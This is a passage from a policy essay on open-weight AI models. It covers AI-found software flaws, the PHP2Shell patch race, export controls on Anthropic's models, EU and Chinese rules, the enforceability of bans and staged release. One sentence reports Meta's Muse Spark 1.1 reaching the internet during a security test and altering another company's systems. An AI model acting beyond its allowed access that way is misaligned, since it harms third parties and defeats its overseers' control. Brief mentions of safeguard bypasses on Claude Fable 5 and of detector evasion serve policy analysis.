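How quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find depends a lot on who they are. A single April release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, after about two months' work by over 100 developers. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) contrasts this with radare2, a free program for analysing other software, which pancake maintains as a hobby, mostly alone. In October, Anthropic's free scanning service sent pancake 372 reports of flaws, and pancake spotted no false positives among them. The project's policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours.

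VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) suggests that many projects have this problem. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. By early November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings in open source software and marked 217 of them as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

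VulnCheck has its own security services to sell, and these numbers make the repair rate look lower than it is. As Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, the public record covers only open source projects, so it leaves out any fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have made to their own products. Some findings are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But even if the true number of repairs were ten times higher, it would still be under 6% of the findings.

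So defenders are mostly short of people to check and repair flaws, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Another free model that finds flaws wouldn't do much about that shortage. A model that writes good patches would help more, though someone still has to make sure that a patch doesn't break anything.

Attackers don't seem to have taken much advantage of AI-discovered flaws so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that AI was helping research on flaws more than it was helping attacks. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. The figures are encouraging, but they leave out any flaw that a criminal found with AI and kept secret.

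### PHP's October emergency

PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, is the best-documented test of whether defenders can stay ahead of attackers. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) covers most of the history.

In 2024 a developer fixing another problem noticed the first signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody had a practical way to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. PHP's security team couldn't agree on one, so the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

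Calif, a security company, began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August it reported a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's Wiz team did so on 24 August. Fixing it became the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation, and some of them eventually worked through weekends. PHP released fixes for this flaw and a related one on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

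The flaws stayed secret from the public until the day before, when their official identifiers began to circulate online. British and European Union agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and Japanese banks did so. Some attackers had known earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

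Even so, the disaster that many people expected didn't happen. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attacks by 22 October, despite millions of attempts. The researcher running decoy servers later recorded 35 successful attacks, but he had deliberately made the servers easier to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

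The security researcher James Pavur tested whether unskilled people with AI could do it. He put the key to $500 of bitcoin on a vulnerable server and invited anyone to steal it. Pavur (2026), in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, reports that tens of thousands of people tried and one succeeded. He concluded that relatively unskilled attackers can't yet exploit this kind of flaw. (The experiment says less about skilled attackers, since somebody with a reliable way into most of the world's websites would hardly reveal it for $500.)

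OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more modest, saying that no model can yet find every bug with simple prompts and that its own knowledge of PHP's history was more important than the model (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Calif used only models available to the general public, so attackers could have paid for the same help.

This supports the letter's optimism about defence, at least for software. But the models that found the flaws were closed, so the case is evidence that AI helps defenders but not that they need the weights. Open weights would matter more to defenders who couldn't afford a closed service, or whose legitimate security work the service refused to do. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access for defenders short of money, which would solve the cost problem while the subsidy lasts.

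The defenders also had a long head start. Attackers seem to have known about the flaw for about four days before the patch was ready. If they had found it using a newly published model on 11 August, they would have had 71 days.

The October repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from that repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP. Even in software, which may be the best case for defenders, protecting everyone takes months.

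### Do open weights make the models themselves safer?

The signers of the July letter also argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as they do with open source software. Researchers have used open weights this way. The 2023 experiment with a model derived from LLaMA, for example, exposed a flaw in ChatGPT's safety training. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

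This research may do more to protect closed models than open ones, though. A closed service can apply a new safeguard against misuse to every customer at once, whereas criminals running an open model have no reason to install it.

Publishing a safeguard can also help people get around it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a 2019 model built to write and detect fake news. When its developers kept only the articles that had got past the detector, the detector was worse at spotting them unless it first trained on many new examples.

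Amodei seems right that open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, though he sees some promise in new training methods that might make open models safer, including one that Anthropic worked on with the company AE Studio. The letter is also right that safety research would suffer without open models.

### Who has power when the weights are private?

If the best models existed only on a few companies' machines, those companies would decide who could use them, for what and at what price. A government could control everyone's access by pressuring three or four chief executives. The July letter adds that a handful of closed models would be single points of failure, since a breach or malfunction at one company could affect all its customers at once.

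Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that dissidents can avoid two problems with closed AI services by running a model on their own laptops. An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude has to trust the company with the plan, but governments can demand users' information, and spies or dishonest employees can steal it. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a bank they trust, which excludes billions of people.

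Gladstein says the Foundation has helped dozens of leading activists use AI. He has seen activists create online museums for political prisoners and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He doesn't say how many of these projects relied on open weights, and he admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need. An activist who wants the best open model has to rent a server, whose owner might also hand over data, but can at least choose one in a country where the secret police have no influence.

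The same privacy protects criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Dissidents and small criminal gangs are both in it. A rich state's secret police are mostly outside it, because they can pay people to build what they need.

Publishing weights shifts power from states and large companies to small groups of every kind. This is probably good when those groups are organising protests, reporting news or running businesses, but clearly not when they are making pathogens.

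### A closer race

Openness may also affect the competition to build the most advanced AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought the short-term effects would be mostly good, but he was much less sure about the period just before somebody builds an AI that far surpasses humans. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, more of them will be close to the lead, and the leader will have less time to spend on safety.

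Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to make it safe. It can do this and still be first if it leads its rivals by a year, but with a three-month lead it has to cut the work short or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could use it without falling behind. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, as with the unilateralist's curse.

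Bostrom was writing about source code and research ideas, which help a competitor more than weights do. But published weights can still make it expensive for a company to pause. If open models are three months behind, a company that paused for six months would end up selling a worse model than its customers could download for free.

Keeping weights private wouldn't end the race, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete, and rivals can distil closed models through the services their developers sell. In late July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison says they worry about intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress from automated research. Closed companies already seem to feel most of the pressure Bostrom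 feared, so openness may add less than he expected.

Bostrom acknowledges that a close race also has an advantage, because it makes one developer less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Preventing this was part of the original reason for founding OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

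Bostrom doubts that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check. The systems might not stay under human control, and if developers all built on the same published code, their systems could share the same flaw. The risk of a shared flaw also weakens the letter's argument about single points of failure. Ten companies running copies of one open model are better protected against a power cut than one company, but not against a mistake in the model's training.

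### Free weights, expensive chips

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how sharing ideas affects who wins. Suppose building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a person working alone has a chance *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea and *p*ᵏ of finding them all. A team of *n* has a chance *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*) for each idea and *q*ᵏ for the whole set.

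If *ry* is 0.1, a person working alone has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. When the project takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, it is only 6.6 times as likely. So openness greatly improves a small group's chances. But Bostrom points out that if only one idea were missing and plenty of chips were available, openness would make it more likely that a small group would end up with all the power.

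He admits that the model is too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of computation. In 2026 almost no one can afford to build a leading model, whatever ideas they have. Bostrom expected that once code was public, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, so influence over AI would depend more on existing wealth. Amodei also relies on the need for computing power when he says that China can't build better models than America without American chips. He cares much more about who gets the chips than about who publishes weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never releases.

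Chips matter for using models as well as for training them. With the same free weights, someone with one suitable machine can run one copy of a model, while a company with 10,000 machines can run 10,000 copies on the same problem and get far more done. This may help defenders, because large technology companies have more machines than criminals do, but it also means that publishing weights doesn't do much to spread power.

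Control of some of the institutions that support openness is concentrated too. Gladstein, who admires Nvidia's Jensen Huang for promoting open weights, mentions that the company has acquired Hugging Face. The leading seller of AI chips therefore owns the main site where people get open models.

Open weights give everybody a fallback. A company that raises its prices or treats its customers badly will lose some of them to a free model that is only a few months behind. But the fallback stays good only as long as somebody with many chips keeps publishing new models. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work a year from now, but it would probably be far behind the models a few companies were selling or keeping for themselves.

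## What have governments restricted, and could a ban work?

As of December 2026, neither the United States, the European Union nor China has a general ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. The EU imposes extra duties on the developers of the largest models, and China has drafted export controls that could slow releases. The most drastic American action so far targeted a closed model.

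### American policy since 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, considered whether the government should restrict, monitor or promote open weights. It recommended monitoring them and building the capacity to respond if they became too dangerous. NTIA warns in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that restrictions would hinder safety research, could drive investment and talent abroad, and would leave the risks in place if other countries kept publishing. A rule based on size could also miss known harms. The models NTIA was asked to study had at least ten billion parameters, but people were making child sexual abuse images with smaller ones.

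NTIA admitted that monitoring would be expensive and that unexpected harms would still need a response. The government has since built some of the capacity to monitor, and CAISI tested GLM-5.3 soon after its release. It is much less clear how the government could respond to harms once a model's weights have been released.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, two days before companies had to comply.

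Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, the order set up voluntary cooperation with developers and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models.

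### The action against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

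Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But most of what is publicly known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

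The controls lasted 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that exports no longer needed a licence. But he had told Anthropic that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

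If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the letter could have stopped the company from serving the model, but every downloaded copy would have kept working. The ability to withdraw a closed model is a safety advantage. It also gives officials a lot of power, since they made a product with hundreds of millions of users disappear without publicly explaining what was wrong with it.

### A review that leaves out open models

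On 4 August, officials showed AI companies the voluntary review that the June order had called for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release. The review excludes open models, and its terms state that they should not be read as restricting open models after release.

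*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exemption may not last. According to *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report (Mitchell, 2026), officials told the companies at that meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the scheme. The government still hadn't published the terms in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the scheme a de facto licensing system.

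MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption for open-weight models makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights shouldn't excuse Meta from the testing a closed version would get.

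He seems right, particularly because the government could make Meta switch off a closed model but couldn't recall an open one. The best defence of the exemption is that closed models usually develop dangerous abilities first. If the best open model is about three months behind, reviewing closed models gives officials some warning of what will soon be freely available. But the review doesn't let them delay an open release.

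### Plans to limit Chinese models

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American officials discussed how to keep Chinese open models out of American companies. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a mix of regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using these models without banning them. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

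By mid-October it had not done so, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The table also includes measures from *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) and *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026).

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Last reported status |
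|---|---|---|
| Order making hosts liable for security breaches | US companies hosting Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |
| Entity List | People who export to the listed developers | No new listings over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | The Department of Defense | Proposed, but not law by mid-October 2026 |
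| Disclosure rule | US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, though Axios describes it as effectively cutting off American access to a company's models without a licence. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and this didn't stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3 in 2026. A new listing could still frighten customers or make it harder for a developer to get American technology.

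The disclosure rule would rely on companies being embarrassed to admit that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hope this would discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. But these models are already popular, and were the three most used on OpenRouter in October. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

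### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. It treats open-source models more leniently, but withdraws most of this leniency from models with "systemic risk", meaning those so advanced that they could cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
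|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

(The "closed model" column is for a model without systemic risk.)

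The exemption makes sense where a developer has published a model's weights, a description of its architecture and instructions for using it, because companies then don't need the developer to send them the same information. These materials don't reveal what the model was trained on, so the duties about copyright and training data remain.

The extra duties for models with systemic risk address harm to other people, which publishing the weights does not prevent. According to the Act's preamble, compliance may be harder to achieve after an open release, so early notice to regulators is especially important when a developer plans to publish the weights.

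The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 58% of that amount, and its much larger successor, K3, may well exceed the threshold. Training computation is a rough guide to danger. The threshold would miss a small model trained on specialist biology data unless the Commission designated it, and it could include a large model that is harmless.

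Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The Act requires a free and open-source licence, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to sign such an agreement, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model, which could end access to a closed service in Europe but would remove only the official copy of an open model, not the copies other people have made.

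### Will Beijing limit open releases?

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and openness in AI. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that the most restrictive option was barring public release.

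On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

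The exemption protects people who use models already in circulation, but it leaves the treatment of future models unclear. Simplified licensing could be a formality, or it could let officials delay any model they dislike. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. The draft didn't end open releases immediately. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared.

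Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. A speech by Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable and ended with a warning about losing control of it. The government could easily stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably didn't consider the risks of earlier models unacceptable.

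Beijing has good reasons to tolerate publication. Open models have made Chinese technology popular around the world, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves, and put pressure on the prices of American companies that benefit from export controls on chips.

Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to intervene over a cyber threat to Chinese interests than over open models helping dissidents, as people often speculate. Anyone who wanted to reach large numbers of Chinese people would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users say. When he wrote in August, American and British testers had rated the offensive cyber skills of recent Chinese models as significantly behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 later that month, so Beijing may now have more reason to worry.

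### Who would have to obey a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends largely on whether the ban applies to developers, to companies that host the files or run the models, or to everyone who uses the models.

Developers are easiest to control before they publish, because they are few and easy to find. A law could forbid Amazon from releasing the next version of Ergo, and Amazon would almost certainly comply.

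Hosting companies are the next best target. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files. MacCarthy replies that people generally get model weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. Countries also ban guns and child sexual abuse images, even though some criminals ignore the bans.

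Enforcement may be possible, since most criminals don't own a machine that could run Kimi K3. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

But the comparison with guns has limits, because a smuggler has to bring in every gun, whereas one copy of a file can supply everyone. Large cloud companies rent out machines without inspecting everything their customers run, so to enforce a ban they would have to check who their customers are and perhaps monitor what they do. Just Security warns that such checks would destroy the core of open access, and that export controls would do little about misuse at home. The checks would also miss small models, since people can run them on their own computers.

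MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary businesses. It is unclear whether this would be a success, because ordinary businesses produce most of the benefits and are not the most likely attackers.

Suppose a published model produces 100 units of benefit and 150 of harm in a year. A ban on hosting and using it removes 90% of the benefit, because honest companies obey, but only 30% of the harm. The country is worse off, even though the model was harmful overall, because it loses 90 units of benefit and avoids only 45 of harm. The ban would have to prevent more than 60% of the harm to be worthwhile. If the government had prevented the release and nobody else had published an equivalent, the country would have lost 100 units of benefit but avoided all 150 of harm.

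So a rule that applies to developers before they publish code is much more promising than one that applies to users afterwards. A later ban on hosting the code might still be justified if the possible harm were catastrophic, but it would be a poor substitute for a decision made before publication.

### Copies already downloaded

A ban on new releases would leave existing copies in private hands, as the takedowns of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion did. A government could make possession a crime, but it would have no reliable way to know who had the files.

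Websites can automatically detect many known child sexual abuse images by comparing them with a database of digital fingerprints. Detecting a banned model this way would be harder. Its weights also have a fingerprint, but the fingerprint changes if someone fine-tunes the model or compresses it to save memory, so a list of forbidden files would not be enough to detect altered copies.

The Senate defence bill also covers "derivative models", which are made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. That would be hard to apply. Cursor, an American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so Composer 2's users are using a derivative of a Chinese model, perhaps without knowing it. Distillation is harder still to trace, because a distilled model needn't contain any of the original weights. If a company trained its own model partly on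 Kimi's answers, officials would have to decide how many answers make it a derivative.

A ban could still have an effect without reaching old copies. If developers stopped publishing in December 2026, people could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, but companies would gradually fix the flaws it can find. Attackers would have to rely on an ageing model while defenders used new closed ones. This advantage for defenders would be much smaller with biological weapons, which are harder to defend against.

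### Foreign releases

An American ban on publishing weights would currently do little for security. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An attacker who lost access to Ergo could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out ahead in Raschka's comparison. The Wilson Center also objects that foreign open models will remain available regardless of American law.

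Like Lambert and Xu, Just Security expects that ending American releases would also shift the world towards Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries.

An American ban on Chinese models might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese technology, which is one of its purposes. But criminals and spies in other countries would still have the weights and could use them against American targets. An American bank might even be worse off, since it would lose a tool for finding its own security flaws while foreign attackers kept it, though it could still buy a closed model. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, also says that protectionist bans wouldn't address his most serious security concerns.

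MacCarthy proposes that the United States cooperate with China on a few narrow risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He wants the United States to require both closed and open models to meet its safety requirements before they can enter the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply. Since China can stop its companies from publishing models and the United States could pass a law to do the same, an agreement between them could cover most of the leading open models.

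An agreement between the United States and China is the most plausible way for a ban to work, but the two governments have different aims. American officials have mainly talked about theft of intellectual property and dependence on China. China's Commerce Ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but Beijing seems at least as concerned with keeping valuable technology at home. Neither concern gives a government much reason to stop its own companies from publishing a dangerous model if the release hurts a rival. Other countries would also have to join as training becomes cheaper, because one permissive country could undo the agreement.

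A unilateral ban would work better against a model with no foreign equivalent, such as one far better than any other at designing pathogens, at least until someone else caught up. Most proposed bans are much broader.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, so an American ban might not survive in court. In the encryption cases, Bernstein and Junger persuaded appeals judges that source code is expression, although the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case. Courts have not settled whether this reasoning extends to weights.

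In comments that NTIA cites, the Abundance Institute argued that people who want to publish model weights have "a protected speech interest in doing so", because weights, like object code, communicate information to a computer. Mozilla made a more cautious version of the argument, relying on court decisions about source code.

Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, disagrees in his 2024 essay *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, which NTIA cites. Model weights differ from source code because programmers read source code to learn how something works, whereas nobody can read trillions of numbers that way. If sending instructions to a machine were enough to count as speech, a computer virus would count too.

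A defender can answer that researchers learn from weights by studying them with other software, and developers often publish them for this purpose. A table of measurements may also be protected even if people need a computer to understand it. This is a good argument for a research group that shares a model with other scientists, but it seems weaker for a company that publishes one mainly so customers can run it.

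A ban could be lawful even if courts decided that weights were speech. In 2001, an appeals court accepted that the DVD program was speech but upheld the order against publishing it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important government purpose and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

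A narrow rule against publishing models that substantially help people make biological weapons might survive a challenge in American courts. A system that let officials refuse permission to publish for vague reasons would be more likely to be struck down, because those courts are especially suspicious of requiring permission to speak. The government would also have to show that its rule would reduce the harm, which would be difficult if anyone could download an equivalent model from a Chinese developer.

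In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok to leave Chinese ownership or shut down in America, largely because China might collect its users' data. That reason would not easily support a law against Chinese models alone, because a company that runs Kimi on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer. The government would need a different reason, such as hidden flaws in the model or the risk of depending on Chinese technology, and evidence to support it.

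### Countries that rely on other people's models

European businesses lost access to Claude Fable 5 when the US government cut it off because of a dispute with an American company, and they had no say in the matter. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to do this a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

Open weights offer some protection against this. The Canadian news company Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has substantially retrained and runs on its own infrastructure. It could keep using that version even if Alibaba stopped publishing models.

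A country that relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro would start about three months behind the best closed models. If open releases ended and closed models kept improving, it would be about 15 months behind after a year. That lag might be tolerable for translating documents but dangerous for defending a power grid against attackers with newer tools. If the country relied on a closed service instead, it could lose access in one evening, as Fable's customers did, though it could return to the latest models as soon as access resumed.

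The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) argues that countries should invest in their own open models, noting that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models. Few countries can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many could adapt an existing one to their own language and laws.

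However, governments that use open models can still depend on the supplier for services. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models to the telecommunications equipment that Huawei sold worldwide. In this view, China gives away the weights, sells the services around them, and benefits from the resulting dependence. A ministry that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud can lose access to its servers even though nobody can take back the weights.

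Much of the harm from an agreement between Washington and Beijing to stop open releases would fall on these countries. They would have to choose between ageing models and closed services that another government could switch off. They would also gain some protection, because attackers can use open models against hospitals in Kenya or Brazil as easily as against American ones. They would be right to ask for guaranteed access to closed models in return, but the 18 days without Fable 5 give them reason to doubt such a guarantee.

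## What options lie between full release and a ban?

A developer worried about a model can let a few people use it first, publish only part of it, or warn the people it might harm. A government can require tests without banning a whole class of models. We can compare these options by whether they produce knowledge or only delay release, since waiting has option value only if we learn something in the meantime. We can also compare them by which of Stallman's four freedoms users keep.

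### Staged release

When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, it published larger and larger versions. Newer proposals widen access to a single model instead. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes one such path. The company, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in July 2026. The developer decides when to widen access, and might do so in these stages:

- Selected defenders send requests to the model over the internet, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers have it.
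- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, for example to build a tool that detects attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the weights under controlled conditions.
- The public uses a monitored service, which shows how people try to misuse the model.
- The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

Developers learn from the monitored stages, but mainly about common kinds of misuse. Suppose 10,000 people use the service and none attempts anything catastrophic. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no attempts (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a million people then downloaded the weights, 300 of them might attempt something catastrophic.

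People planning a serious crime also have good reason to wait until they can download the model and use it unobserved. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that a developer preparing to publish a model may not want to restrict how people fine-tune the hosted version, because misusers would have less reason to hide without restrictions. This would give the developer a more realistic picture of misuse, but would also allow some real misuse.

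Thinking Machines hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. These are the hard parts. Without them, a company that needs customers can call almost any result good enough. (Thinking Machines also sells a fine-tuning service, which would provide one of the stages.)

Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, as soon as it announced the model, and held back those of a smaller version only until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Its reason was that Inkling isn't at the frontier. Four outside organisations tested the models, and the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests. None of this revealed dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open models. That was a reasonable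 basis for publishing Inkling, but it doesn't show how staged release would work for a model that did badly in testing.

Staged release delays the four freedoms but doesn't remove them, provided the developer reaches the last stage. Supporters of restriction can fairly object that it still ends in the same large, irreversible step as immediate release. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, reports that people had downloaded Z.ai's model 94,403 times within eight days of its release, and that others were already sharing compressed copies. Supporters of open weights worry that a cautious developer can always add another stage. A developer could partly address both concerns by announcing in advance which results would stop the release, and when it will publish if they don't appear.

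### Structured access

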